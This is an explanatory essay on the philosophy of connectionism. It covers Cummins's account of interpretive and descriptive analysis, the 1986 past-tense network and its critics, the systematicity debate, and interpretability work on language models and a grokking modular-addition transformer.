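# Do neural networks compute with symbols? Interpretive and descriptive accounts of trained networks

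## Two ways to describe what a network does

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple numerical units with connections of varying strength between them. It learns its behaviour from examples rather than following rules written out by a programmer. Such networks recognise faces, translate between languages and write text. Researchers can record every number inside a network, but they still disagree about how to describe what the numbers do. One view is that the network only turns one pattern of numbers into another. The other is that some of its inner patterns stand for things such as words, board positions or goals, and that the network processes them because of what they stand for.

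The disagreement goes back to the 1980s, when connectionists in psychology and computer science proposed networks as models of the mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers took an interest because connectionism promised an alternative to the widely held view that the mind resembles a digital computer processing a symbolic language. Both sides needed an account of what it takes for a physical thing to process symbols, and philosophers developed much of that account by considering machines far simpler than any network.

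A machine might be built so that whenever it receives a card with one pattern of holes, it returns a card with another. An engineer could explain this by tracing the circuit. One part carries a current if and only if two gates are closed, that current drives the next part, and so on to the punch. But if the first card asks for the sum of four and four, and the second gives the answer, eight, then the same machine also has a capacity to answer arithmetic questions, and that needs explaining too. A natural explanation would break this capacity into smaller ones of the same kind, such as the capacity to draw a simple inference.

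The example comes from Campbell's 1990 dissertation, *Semantic properties and the computational model of mind*, which presents the theory of explanation in the philosopher Robert Cummins's *The Nature of Psychological Explanation* (1983). In Campbell's account, a descriptive analysis specifies the inputs, the outputs and the steps between them as physical states, while an interpretive analysis specifies them by what they stand for.

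Interpretive analysis is more general than descriptive analysis. Campbell illustrates this with Sargon III, a chess program that ran on both Macintosh and IBM computers. The two machines differed physically, so purely descriptive accounts of how they played would have been unrelated. An interpretive account, which says that the program ranks positions and sorts through variations, is the same for both until it reaches the most elementary steps.

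### The adding machine

Cummins (1989), in the chapter *Interpretational Semantics* of *Meaning and Mental Representation*, defined the relation between the two kinds of analysis precisely, using an adding machine as his example. Addition is a function on numbers, and numbers are not states of any physical object. The machine can only take in button presses (clear, a first numeral, plus, a second numeral, equals) and change its display. In Cummins's terms, it *satisfies* the function *g* from sequences of presses to displays, because the arguments and values of *g* are literally states of the machine. It does not satisfy addition, but it *instantiates* addition by satisfying *g*, whose arguments and values are interpreted as numbers.

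Let I be the interpretation, a mapping from presses and displays to numbers. The machine instantiates addition if there is an I such that, for every sequence of presses x and every display y,

g(x) = y if and only if +(I(x)) = I(y).

Suppose someone presses clear, 2, plus, 3, equals, and the display shows "5". We can get from the presses to the number five in two ways. We can let the machine produce the display and then interpret it, or we can interpret the presses as the pair two and three and then add them. The formula requires the two results to agree every time. Cummins pictures this as London's Tower Bridge, with addition as the upper span, g as the lower span and the interpretation as the towers that join them.

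All causation happens at the physical level. One might analyse a calculator's ability to do arithmetic into adding and subtracting, and those into smaller operations such as carrying a digit. But a carried 1 is a number, and numbers don't cause anything. Only the physical state that represents the 1 can trigger the next operation. So, as Campbell explains, an interpretive analysis has to continue until it reaches elementary steps, and each of those needs a descriptive analysis.

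Another reason, an evidential one, comes from Cummins, who argues in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"* that an analysis which never reaches the physical system gives no reason to believe that the system has the capacity in the way the analysis describes. He compares two machines that both multiply correctly. One uses the method of partial products taught at school, and the other uses repeated addition. Their timing is evidence about which steps each one takes. The second machine takes twice as long to multiply by 24 as by 12, while the first machine's time increases in steps with the number of digits.

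Cummins also argues that the machine represents numbers because it adds, more than the other way round. Most people would start with the display, saying that a shape like "5" means five and that the machine adds because it handles such meanings correctly. Suppose, however, that someone has mislabelled the buttons and crossed the display wires. The shapes still mean to a reader what they always meant, but they no longer match what the machine's states mean, and a person could find that out only by looking for an I that makes the formula true. For Cummins, once the machine's states correspond to the sums, there is no further fact about representation.

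### Which interpretations count

The account would fail if any mapping could serve as I, because the facts of addition can be paired with the facts of multiplication, and every adding machine would then also be a multiplying machine. In Cummins's example, an adding machine displays "4" for both two plus two and one plus three, but under the multiplying interpretation the first "4" has to mean four and the second has to mean three. To interpret the display this way, one has to ignore what it shows and multiply the numbers entered on the buttons, which Cummins calls cheating.

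Cummins tries to rule it out. Requiring I to preserve structure excludes multiplication, because no number behaves in addition as zero behaves in multiplication. But the requirement still allows 2π(x + y), which has the same structure as addition, even though an adding machine clearly doesn't do the multiplying by 2π. Cummins therefore wants the interpretation to be "direct", meaning trivial enough that the system does the calculation itself. He concedes that he cannot define directness. A huge lookup table could hide the forbidden calculation, while a machine that works in base 3 surely adds even if its user finds the conversion as hard as adding. He also has no general rule against interpreting "5" as Richard Nixon and every other display as its usual number. He assumes that a solution exists, on the ground that the ordinary explanation of adding machines is correct and presupposes one.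 This assumption is reasonable for calculators but less so for an unfamiliar device, where nobody knows the right interpretation in advance.

A system can have more than one interpretation, even if we count only legitimate ones. Campbell describes a circuit that has two switches, a red lamp, a blue lamp, and seven simple gates inside. Its behaviour supports two legitimate interpretations.

| Switches down | Lamp lit | Read as binary addition | Read as logic |
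|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | None | 0 + 0 = 00 | Neither A nor B is true |
| One | Red | 0 + 1 or 1 + 0 = 01 | Exactly one of A and B is true |
| Both | Blue | 1 + 1 = 10 | A and B are both true |

Cummins accepts that a machine that adds may also compute something else, and he thinks this doesn't undermine the explanation of how it adds. Other philosophers have gone much further and argued that any system can be interpreted as computing anything.

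### What is inside a network

A network can do the same job as Campbell's circuit. Each *unit* in a network holds a number, its activation. The unit multiplies each number it receives by a *weight*, which is the strength of that connection. It then adds up the results, usually with a constant, and passes the total through a simple fixed function to get its activation. Units come in *layers*, and each layer takes its input from the layer before. A layer's *activation vector* is the list of activations it produces for a given input.

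Let the inputs x₁ and x₂ be 1 when the corresponding switch is down and 0 when it is up. A middle layer has two units, h₁ and h₂. Unit h₁ is 1 if x₁ + x₂ is at least 0.5, and h₂ is 1 if the sum is at least 1.5; otherwise each is 0. The red output comes on if h₁ − h₂ is at least 0.5, and the blue output if h₂ is at least 0.5. The middle layer's activation vector (h₁, h₂) is (0, 0) when neither switch is down, (1, 0) when only one is down, whichever it is, and (1, 1) when both are down. The lamps behave exactly as in the table, although the inner steps differ from those of the seven gates.

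A person chose the weights in this example, but in practice *training* sets them. The weights start at random values. A training program runs the network on an input, measures how far the output is from the correct response, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over a large set of examples. Cummins points out that people can therefore get a network to do a task they have no idea how to do themselves, and afterwards may have little idea how the network does it. Whereas the designer of a calculator starts with the upper span of the bridge and builds a lower span to match, someone who has trained a network has the whole lower span, including every weight, and must look for the towers. Cummins compares this to archaeologists digging up an adding machine with no clue to its notation.

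Researchers have two main tools for the search. One is the *probe*, a small model trained to read a chosen property from a network's activation vectors. In the lamp network, the simple probe h₁ + h₂ recovers the number of switches that are down. If a probe succeeds on inputs it was not trained on, the activations carry information about the property. Cummins's problem with directness also arises here, because a sufficiently powerful probe could compute the property from other information in the activations. Researchers therefore often prefer probes that can do little more than take a weighted sum.

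A network can also contain information that doesn't affect its output. If the middle layer had a third unit that copied the first switch but had outgoing weights of zero, a probe could read the switch's position perfectly from that unit, but the unit would not affect the lamps. Researchers detect such cases with an *intervention*, in which they change an activation while the network runs and check whether the output changes as their interpretation predicts. When both switches are down, the middle layer holds (1, 1). If this vector stands for a count, forcing h₂ to 0 should lower the count from two to one and change the output from 10 to 01. The output does change this way, turning the blue lamp off and the red one on. Forcing the third unit to a new value would have no effect on the output.

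The intervention is good evidence that the middle layer matters and that its states are organised as the interpretation requires. But it doesn't support the arithmetic reading over the logical one, because on the logical reading the same change turns "both are true" into "exactly one is true", which predicts the same lamp.

### Vehicle, content and symbol

The vector (1, 1) in the lamp network is a *vehicle*, a physical state or pattern of activity that represents something. Its *content* is what it represents, which here is "two" or "both are true". One content can have many vehicles, and the last example shows one vehicle with two candidate contents. Cummins separates two corresponding research problems. He assigns empirical science the problem of identifying which states of a system represent something, and the philosophy of science the problem of explaining what makes any state a representation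 with the content it has.

Whether a network represents anything depends on the answer to the philosophical question, and the proposed answers differ in what they count as evidence. One proposal is that a state represents what it covaries with. Scientists call a structure in a frog's visual system a motion detector because it fires when something moves in front of the frog, and a probe result is the same sort of evidence. But covariance alone counts too many things as represented, as an example that Cummins takes from the philosopher Ruth Millikan shows. The direction of a bee's dance represents the location of flowers, but it also covaries with the absence of a cloud of insecticide in that direction. Millikan proposes to solve this problem by looking at history. The dance persists because it has led bees to food. Another proposal ties a state's content to its role in the workings of the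 system, and interventions give the most direct evidence of that role.

A system can represent without containing symbols in the classical sense. A classical symbol is a reusable element that combines with others into structures, and the system processes it according to its form and its place in the structure. For example, the numerals "12" and "21" contain the same two digits, and the school method of addition treats each digit according to its shape and its column. A speedometer needle represents speed, but it has no parts that could recur in another arrangement. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn made this distinction central to their attack on connectionism in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They argued that connectionists and classical theorists both believe in representational states, but only classical theorists hold that these states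 have a combinatorial syntax, something like the grammar of a language.

The word "symbol" also has looser uses. Vera and Simon's *Situated Action* (1993) defines a symbol system as one that has a memory for symbols and symbol structures, and processes that form these structures from sensory stimuli, modify them, and use them to cause movement. Cummins is willing to call connectionist representations symbols, but he distinguishes them from the symbols in a conventional program, where the machine computes with the same items that have an interpretation. In a network that spreads a representation over many units, the computation works on individual activations and weights, while only the whole pattern stands for something. Two people who disagree about whether networks "have symbols" can therefore each be right by their own definition.

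Even if everyone agreed on which inner states carry meaning and what they mean, they could still disagree about whether the meanings explain anything. The philosopher Stephen Stich argued in 1983, in a challenge that Cummins restates, that if the effects of an inner state depend only on its non-semantic properties, an explanation can leave out its meaning. Cummins replies that this mistakes what needs to be explained. We can explain why a particular display follows a particular sequence of button presses without mentioning meanings, but we need them to explain why the machine adds, because addition relates numbers, and only an interpretation connects the machine's states with numbers.

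His reply works best where there is an independent account of what the system is supposed to compute, as mathematics provides for addition. Cummins doubts that anything comparable exists for recognising faces or finding the way home, and he notes elsewhere that no single function from positions to moves amounts to playing chess intelligently. Many of the tasks that people now train networks to do may also lack such an account.

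Four positions recur in disputes over particular networks, and all of them can accept the same descriptive analysis down to the last weight.

- Realism holds that some inner states really do represent, whatever an observer finds convenient; Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, argues for a realist approach of this kind to the mind.
- Deflationism, which Frances Egan defends, holds that content is a useful gloss on an explanation that is complete without it.
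- Instrumentalism treats the ascription of content as a predictive stance, an idea familiar from the work of Daniel Dennett, and judges it by how well it predicts.
- Eliminativism holds that a physical or dynamical account is enough and that talk of content should go.

Cummins is hard to place among them. He denies that representation is anything more than a successful match between two functions, which sounds deflationary, but he also insists that any explanation of how the machine adds must include the interpretation.

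## The past-tense network of 1986 and the argument it began

Much of the dispute about symbols in networks began with a small network that turned English verbs into their past tenses. In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), the psychologists Rumelhart and McClelland used it to challenge the idea that speakers have rules of grammar in their heads.

Rumelhart and McClelland chose the past tense because of the way children learn it. Young children at first use only a few past tenses, mostly of common irregular verbs such as "came" and "went", and tend to get them right. Later they start saying "comed" and "goed". Around the same time they can form the past tense of a verb that an experimenter has just invented, turning "rick" into "ricked". The correct irregular forms then return over several years. Adults don't say "goed", so many psychologists concluded that children had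 worked out a rule and were applying it too widely. Rumelhart and McClelland wanted to know whether a network without such a rule would go through the same stages.

### How the network learned verbs

A set of active units has no order, so Rumelhart and McClelland represented the sequence of sounds in a verb by coding each sound together with its neighbours. The three sounds in "came", k, a and m, give the overlapping triples start-k-a, k-a-m and a-m-end. The overlaps are usually enough to recover the order. However, 35 sounds give 42,875 possible triples even before counting word boundaries, and a network with one unit for each would need about two billion connections.

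They therefore used coarser units. Each one stands for a triple of phonetic features, such as a consonant that interrupts the airflow, a vowel, and another interrupting consonant. The sounds k-a-m and the sounds of "bid" both turn this unit on. One set of 460 units represents the verb's stem, and another 460 represent its past tense. Each sound triple turns on 16 units, plus many others that match it except for one neighbouring sound. This deliberate blurring helps the network apply what it learns about one verb to verbs that sound similar.

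Every input unit connects to every output unit, with no middle layer. Output unit i adds up the weights from the active input units,

netᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼaⱼ,

where aⱼ is 1 if input unit j is on and 0 if it is off. The output unit then comes on with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(netᵢ − θᵢ)/T)).

Here θᵢ is the unit's threshold and T sets how random the response is. If the total equals the threshold, the unit has an even chance of coming on. If it exceeds the threshold by 3T, the chance is about 95%. During training, a program compares each output unit with the correct past tense. If a unit is wrongly off, the program adds 1 to its weights from all active input units and lowers its threshold by 1. If a unit is wrongly on, the program does the reverse.

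Rumelhart and McClelland used a toy network with eight input and eight output units to show why this produces a dip in performance. The units form three groups (1 to 3, 4 to 6, and 7 and 8), and every input pattern turns on one unit in each group. The regular output keeps the units from the first two groups and swaps 7 with 8, so (2, 4, 7) becomes (2, 4, 8). The one exception is (1, 4, 7), which stays the same. They first trained the network on the exception and one regular pattern, and it got each output unit right close to 90% of the time. They then trained it on all 18 patterns. Seventeen of these push the weights towards swapping, and after ten rounds the network was swapping the exception too. By 500 rounds, the connections from units 1 and 4 had become strong enough to override the swap when both units were active, so the same set of weights handled the exception and the regular patterns.

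The full network learned in a similar way. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained it for ten rounds on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular. They then added 410 more verbs, 334 of them regular, and trained it for another 190 rounds. Performance on the common irregular verbs dropped as soon as the new verbs were added. From about round 11 to round 30, the regularised forms of these verbs were stronger than the correct forms, which then recovered. By the end, the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

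The network also matched some finer details of children's errors. Younger children tend to add the ending to the stem, as in "goed", while forms such as "wented" become more common later. In the network, the stem plus "-ed" was also stronger at first, and the two kinds of error were about equally strong after 100 rounds. For these tests, Rumelhart and McClelland supplied a few candidates for each verb, such as "gave", "give", "gived" and "gaved", and measured how well each one accounted for the active output units, rather than having the network produce forms freely.

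### Where the rule is supposed to be

Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that their account of how children learn the past tense needed no rule except as a description of the language. They borrowed a comparison with a honeycomb. A rule can describe the honeycomb's regular shape, but the shape forms because balls of wax press on each other, and the wax contains no statement of the rule.

In Cummins's terms, the network satisfies a function from one list of 460 ones and zeros to another, apart from some randomness. If we interpret the units as features of sounds, it also instantiates, approximately, the function from stems to past tenses. Both sides can accept this interpretation, but they disagree about the steps between stem and past tense. In a rule-based interpretive analysis, the speaker identifies the verb, checks memory for an irregular past tense, and adds the regular ending if there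 is none. Rumelhart and McClelland's descriptive analysis has one step, the weighted sum, which is the same for regular, irregular and new verbs, so nothing in it corresponds to deciding whether a verb is regular.

The honeycomb comparison shows that a system can follow a pattern without containing a written statement of it. That doesn't settle whether the network uses rules, because a calculator's circuits also carry digits without containing a written rule for carrying. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince similarly note in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988) that rules are equally hard to find in the circuit diagram of a computer running a program that proves theorems. To decide whether a system works by a rule, we need to know whether its inner states match the rule's intermediate steps. Cummins used timing to tell two multiplying machines apart. For the past-tense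 network, the main evidence is which verbs it gets wrong, and how.

### Pinker and Prince's criticisms

Pinker and Prince admired the model's precision but thought it was wrong about language. Some of their objections concern the way it codes sounds. The Australian language Oykangand has the words "albal", meaning straight, and "albalbal", meaning ramrod straight. Both contain the same set of triples, so the network represents them identically. "Slit" and "silt", which sound alike to people, have no triples in common, and the coarser feature units only partly fix this. The network could also learn to reverse every word, turning "pit" into "tip", as easily as it learns to leave words unchanged, although no human language forms words by reversing them.

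Another objection is that the network receives only a verb's sounds, so it must treat "ring" and "wring" identically, although their past tenses are "rang" and "wrung". Baseball commentators also say that a batter "flied out", even though the past tense of "fly" is usually "flew". Pinker and Prince explain that the baseball verb comes from the noun "fly ball", and that only verb roots can be irregular, so a verb made from a noun takes the regular ending. On this account, speakers who say "flied" rely on the verb's derivation, which the network can't detect from its sounds.

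They also give evidence for an intermediate step between the stem and the past tense. The regular ending has three pronunciations, as in "walked", "jogged" and "patted", and the same three appear under the same conditions in adjectives made from nouns, such as "hooked", "long-nosed" and "one-handed". The plural "-s" varies in much the same way. A rule-based account explains these parallels with one rule that attaches an ending to the stem and general pronunciation rules that then adjust the result, whatever the ending is for. A network that maps stems directly to past tenses has no such intermediate form, and separate networks for plurals and adjectives would each have to learn the pattern again.

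The most direct test used 72 regular verbs that the network had never seen. This time it could produce any string of sounds, and Rumelhart and McClelland counted a form as a response if its strength was above 0.2. They reported that the correct form passed this threshold for 60 of the 66 verbs that had any response. Pinker and Prince used the same outputs and counted 24 failures out of 72.

| Result for an unseen regular verb | Number of verbs | Rumelhart and McClelland | Pinker and Prince |
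|---|---|---|---|
| Only the correct form | 48 | Success | Success |
| The correct form and at least one wrong one | 12 | Success | Failure |
| Only a wrong form | 6 | Failure | Failure |
| No form above the threshold | 6 | Left out | Failure |

The network produced wrong forms such as "membled" for "mailed" and "toureder" for "toured", and gave no response to some verbs, including "jump", "pump" and "soak". Pinker and Prince suggest that these verbs may have shared too few features with the training verbs. A rule that adds an ending to the stem treats "stem" as a variable that any verb can fill, whatever it sounds like. The network has only connections between particular features, so it cannot represent "any stem".

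Rumelhart and McClelland had anticipated part of this criticism. They pointed out that kindergarten and first-grade children in a classic experiment gave the regular past tense of invented verbs only 51% of the time. They also suggested that extra connections among the output units could filter out bizarre forms, though they hadn't tried it. Pinker and Prince replied that children outgrow this difficulty, and that adults are never at a loss for the past tense of "soak" and recognise their slips as slips. Their reply seems right if the 1986 network is meant to model adult speakers, but it leaves open whether a better network would make the same mistakes.

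The similarity to children's development is also weaker evidence than it first appears. The dip began when Rumelhart and McClelland added 410 mostly regular verbs all at once. They admitted that this exaggerated the change in a child's experience, but argued that children's vocabularies do grow explosively at some point. Pinker and Prince then sketched a program that learns explicit rules and would also produce a dip, so the dip doesn't show that a learner works without such rules. The program stores candidate rules and strengthens each one whenever a verb fits it. In their illustration, "spoke" at first scores 0.75 because it closely matches an irregular pattern, while "speaked" scores 0.4. As the program learns more regular verbs, the regular rule strengthens until "speaked" scores 0.8 and replaces "spoke".

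### The systematicity argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 attack was more general. They argued from three premises that no network could replace the classical picture of the mind, however well it handled verbs.

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. Classical symbols explain why. Both thoughts contain the same symbols in different positions, and the mind processes them according to those positions.
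3. A network either has symbols of this kind or lacks them. If it lacks them, its systematicity remains unexplained. If it has them, it merely implements a classical system.

They concluded that connectionism either is an inadequate theory of the mind or describes the hardware on which a classical mind runs.

The claim that thought is systematic gets much of its plausibility from language. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe systematicity in language as lawful relationships between abilities, so that anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can understand "Paul loves Jerry". Speakers who understand only one of these are hard to find. Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast ordinary speakers with someone who has memorised a phrase book and might easily know one sentence without the other. But not every part of language is systematic in this way. Pinker and Prince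 observe that people happily "forgo the pleasure" of something but find "forwent" almost unusable. This example concerns verb forms and doesn't refute systematicity in thought, but it suggests that we should establish case by case how far systematicity extends. Arguing from language to thought also requires assuming that thoughts share the structure of the sentences that express them.

Classical symbols make systematicity possible but don't guarantee it, so they don't fully explain it. A program with one rule for all sentences of the form "x loves y" will be systematic, but a programmer could use the same symbols to write a program that accepts "John loves Mary" and rejects "Mary loves John". The classical theorist must also assume that the mind's rules are general. A connectionist could similarly assume that training produces weights that treat John and Mary alike. The classical theorist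 still has some advantage, because a general rule is simple to state in a symbolic system, whereas in an unconstrained network the systematic weights are one possibility among a great many. Pinker and Prince's objection about reversed words has the same form.

A network without classical symbols would be like the phrase book if it had one unit for "John loves Mary" and an unrelated unit for "Mary loves John". In the verb network, however, words share units, and learning one verb changes the response to others. This sharing might produce systematic behaviour without classical symbols. An experiment could show that a network can be systematic, but that wouldn't satisfy Fodor and Pylyshyn, who want an explanation of why a mind that can think one of these thoughts must be able to think the other. Whether their demand is fair depends on whether systematicity is a law of thought or something minds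 learn from a systematic world.

The remaining charge, "mere implementation", applies to a network that has classical symbols. It compares the network to a computer's circuits, which matter to an engineer but not to someone explaining what the program does. Pinker and Prince say that if a network did implement a symbolic program, we could match its states with the program's intermediate steps, see parts of the program appear as the network learned, and see parts disappear when it was damaged. Systematic behaviour alone doesn't establish any of this. They also describe an intermediate possibility, in which a network's states have meanings, but those meanings and the operations on them differ from those of familiar symbolic theories. They place the verb network here because each of its units stands for something, although no linguist would have chosen those triples as the basic elements of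 speech.

A program and a circuit diagram both describe a computer exactly, the diagram at a lower level. If the symbolic rules described a network only approximately, the network wouldn't be implementing them in this sense.

### Smolensky's level below concepts

Smolensky (1988) developed that possibility in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*. He distinguishes a conceptual level, where theorists describe the mind with symbols that mean roughly what words mean, from a subconceptual level, where the elements, which he calls subsymbols, are the activities of individual units. A network typically uses many subsymbols where a traditional theory uses one symbol, and it combines them by arithmetic. In the past-tense network, roughly speaking, the whole pattern across a verb's 460 units stands for the verb, while each unit stands for something finer that speakers never consciously think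 about.

Smolensky holds that the exact account of how the mind works is at the lower level. Rules at the conceptual level are approximately true, as Newtonian mechanics is of objects whose exact behaviour follows from quantum mechanics. Newton's laws predict accurately over a wide range, but physicists don't expect to find them stored in the particles.

He explains the approximation by saying that networks satisfy many "soft" constraints at once. A soft constraint is one that others can outweigh, such as a single connection that makes a "t" at the end of a word more likely. The equation for the verb network shows how such constraints can produce what looks like a hard rule. If the connections jointly push a unit to 10T above its threshold, it comes on more than 99.99% of the time, so an observer who sees only such clear cases will report a rule without exceptions. If the connections conflict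 and the total lands near the threshold, the unit comes on about half the time.

Smolensky's view that symbolic rules only approximate what a network does answers the charge of mere implementation, since a program the network implemented would describe it exactly. The view can also be tested. In physics, the deeper theory predicts where Newton's laws fail, and experiments confirm the predictions. A subconceptual theory should likewise predict where people depart from the rules. The verb network has a mixed record on this test. It produced "slept" as the past tense of "slip" and "sept" for "sip", apparently following "sleep" and "keep", and people do sometimes extend irregular patterns, though often as a joke. But it also produced "membled" for "mail", a departure from the rule that people don't make.

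Smolensky acknowledged that it was "far from clear" whether connectionist models had enough computational power for high-level thought. His view also doesn't answer the systematicity argument by itself, because even an approximate regularity needs an explanation. He later proposed the tensor product as a way to build structured representations from vectors, but Fodor and Brian McLaughlin denied that it explained systematicity.

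### Rule and analogy in later networks

Researchers kept building past-tense networks for years. Some added a middle layer and varied how many verbs of each kind the network was trained on. In one exchange, supporters of a symbolic learning program reported that it generalised to unseen verbs far better than networks did, but a redesigned network then outperformed it. So the 1986 network's poor score doesn't show what networks in general can do. Twenty-five years later, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) found it unclear who had won the argument. They argue that the 1986 network's lasting effect was to shift research towards the role of language statistics in learning.

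The question has since moved to large language models, which are networks trained to predict the next word or word fragment in enormous amounts of text. They inflect familiar verbs correctly, but a system could do this by rule or by analogy. A rule applies to anything in the right category, however unusual, while an analogical system treats a new item like the most similar items it has already processed. The two predict the same past tense for ordinary regular verbs. Their predictions differ when similar words suggest a different form from the one a word's category requires, as with "flied out", or when there are hardly any similar words. Pinker and Prince note that "anastomose" is a rare verb but its past tense sounds no odder than its present.

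Agreement between subjects and verbs provides some evidence. Researchers give a model a phrase such as "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities it assigns to "is" and "are". A model that followed the nearest noun would favor "is", while one that tracked the subject would favor "are". According to Millière and Buckner, many such experiments show that modern models are sensitive to sentence structure. They cite a 2025 experiment by Ahuja and colleagues, who trained models only on text in which subjects and verbs stood next to each other. The models still got agreement right in new sentences where many words separated the two. This rules out simple copying of adjacent pairs, but it is weaker evidence against analogy in general, because a model could still compare new sentences with old ones by a more abstract similarity, such as which noun is the subject.

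Interventions show more about the mechanism. Lasri and colleagues (2022; also described by Millière and Buckner) erased information about singular and plural from a model's activations and found that its subject-verb agreement got worse. So the information that a probe recovers about number does affect the model's output.

Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*, concludes from findings like these that language models combine both kinds of processing. She argues that they need to because language is a mixture. Adding "-ed" is close to a strict rule, "sang" and "drank" follow a partial pattern, and the difference between "fast" and "swift" follows no clear rule. She also notes that the curve many networks use to turn a unit's total input into its activation is nearly all-or-nothing at the extremes and graded in the middle, so one network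 can do both. The verb network used the same curve to set its probabilities.

Boleda uses "near-symbolic" to mean that a small part of the network is causally involved in handling a single linguistic construct, such as grammatical number. This is a weaker condition than Fodor and Pylyshyn's. A unit that tracks whether the subject is plural could meet it even if the unit didn't combine with others into a structure and wasn't processed according to its place in one. So Boleda could be right about language models, and Fodor and Pylyshyn could still deny that those models contain symbols.

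## A network that learned to add

We have an exact theory of what a network that adds should compute, but nobody has one for a past-tense network. Researchers have also analyzed small networks that learned to add in far more detail than anyone managed for the verb network. The best-known example, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), explains how a small transformer does it. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, have *attention* layers, which combine information from different positions in the input.

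The network adds two numbers *modulo* a prime number P, giving the remainder after dividing their sum by P. Clocks do the same with 12. Eight hours after 7 o'clock is 3 o'clock, because 15 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 3. Nanda and colleagues used P = 113. The network takes two numbers and an equals sign as input and produces a score, or *logit*, for each of the 113 possible answers. The highest-scoring one is its answer.

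Each number enters as an arbitrary label, so nothing in the input indicates that 6 comes after 5. There are 12,769 possible pairs, and Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them. It soon got all the training pairs right but still failed on the rest. It got nearly all of those right only after about 10,000 rounds of training. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*. A memorised list of training pairs would have no entries for the other 70%, so by then the network must have acquired a more general procedure.

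### From numbers to angles

The procedure is easiest to follow on a clock face, where each hour takes up 30°. The number 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. The angles add up to 450°, which is a full turn plus 90°, and 90° is the position of 3. Adding angles discards full turns, just as addition modulo 12 discards multiples of 12.

The network stores an angle as two numbers, its cosine and its sine, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. The number a gets the angle wa, where w = 360° × k/P. The whole number k is called the *frequency*, and it sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are on the circle. Two identities from school trigonometry then give the coordinates of the sum:

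cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

For 7 and 8 on the clock, the first line comes to 0 and the second to 1, which are the coordinates of 90°. For each candidate answer c, the network then computes the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

The score is highest, at 1, when c equals a + b. In the example it reduces to sin(30° × c), which peaks at c = 3.

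However, 3 scores only slightly higher than 2 and 4, which both score 0.87. With 113 numbers on one circle, the numbers on either side of the correct answer would score 0.998. The network therefore uses several circles with different frequencies and adds up their scores. Suppose the clock had a second circle on which each hour takes up 150°. On that circle, 2 and 4 would score −0.87, cancelling their scores on the first. The total for 3 would be 2, and no other total would exceed 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

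### Evidence from inside the network

Nanda and colleagues found these frequencies in the weights. The first weight matrix assigns each number an *embedding*, a vector of 128 values. To see how the embeddings vary across the numbers 0 to 112, they applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a series of values into waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had any real strength, and the later layers made significant use of five of them. The weights that turn the last hidden layer into logits form a 113-by-512 matrix. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, reproduce it with an error of less than 0.55% of its size.

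If the interpretation is right, the hidden layer's activations along these ten directions should match the sines and cosines of the sum a + b. They do, with a single term such as cos(w(a + b)) accounting for 93% to 98% of the variation along each direction. For 433 of the 512 individual units, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explains over 85% of the variation.

To test whether these patterns affected the answer, Nanda and colleagues used *ablations*, which delete part of a network's activity or replace it with something simpler. The table gives the network's loss, a measure of error, after each ablation. Guessing evenly among the 113 possible answers would give a loss of about 4.7.

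| Intervention | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 units with their formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the hidden layer | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits with a sum of five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Delete the ten directions from the hidden layer | 5.27 |

Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits also raised the loss considerably, while deleting any other frequency did not raise it. I think the last row of the table and these single deletions are the strongest evidence, because they show that the network depends on these particular waves.

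The sum of five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the logits, and it does better at addition than the network. So the interpretation idealises the network. The remaining 5% is part of what the network does, but it doesn't help the network add.

### What each account predicts

In the descriptive account, the network looks up a vector for each number and forms weighted sums of these vectors, with weights that depend on the vectors themselves. It multiplies the result by a matrix, sets negative values to zero, and multiplies by further matrices to get 113 logits. Anyone with the network's weights can use this account to calculate every logit exactly, including the 5% that the cosines miss. The account also covers cases where the interpretation gives no answer, such as an input vector that doesn't stand for any number.

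*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives the interpretive account, on which the network represents numbers as rotations and composes those rotations. On this account, composing rotations is how the network adds, because rotations by multiples of 1/113 of a turn combine exactly as numbers do under addition modulo 113.

In principle, the descriptive account also gives the result of every ablation, since someone could run the altered network. But it gives no reason to delete those ten directions rather than any others. It also applies to only one set of weights. A second network trained from a different random start will have different weights, and we can't tell from the first network's weights what to expect. The interpretation predicts that the second network will also have circles, possibly with other frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found broadly the same mechanism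 in networks with other primes, other numbers of layers and other amounts of training data.

The interpretation also revealed a slow change behind grokking that the accuracy figures had hidden. Nanda and colleagues calculated how well the network would have done at each point in training using only its five final frequencies, which they could identify only by interpreting the network. This measure started to improve well before performance on unseen pairs did. The circles formed gradually between about rounds 1,400 and 9,400, while the network still relied on memorised answers. Performance on unseen pairs jumped afterwards, as training, which penalised large weights, removed the memorised answers.

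### A second procedure for the same sums

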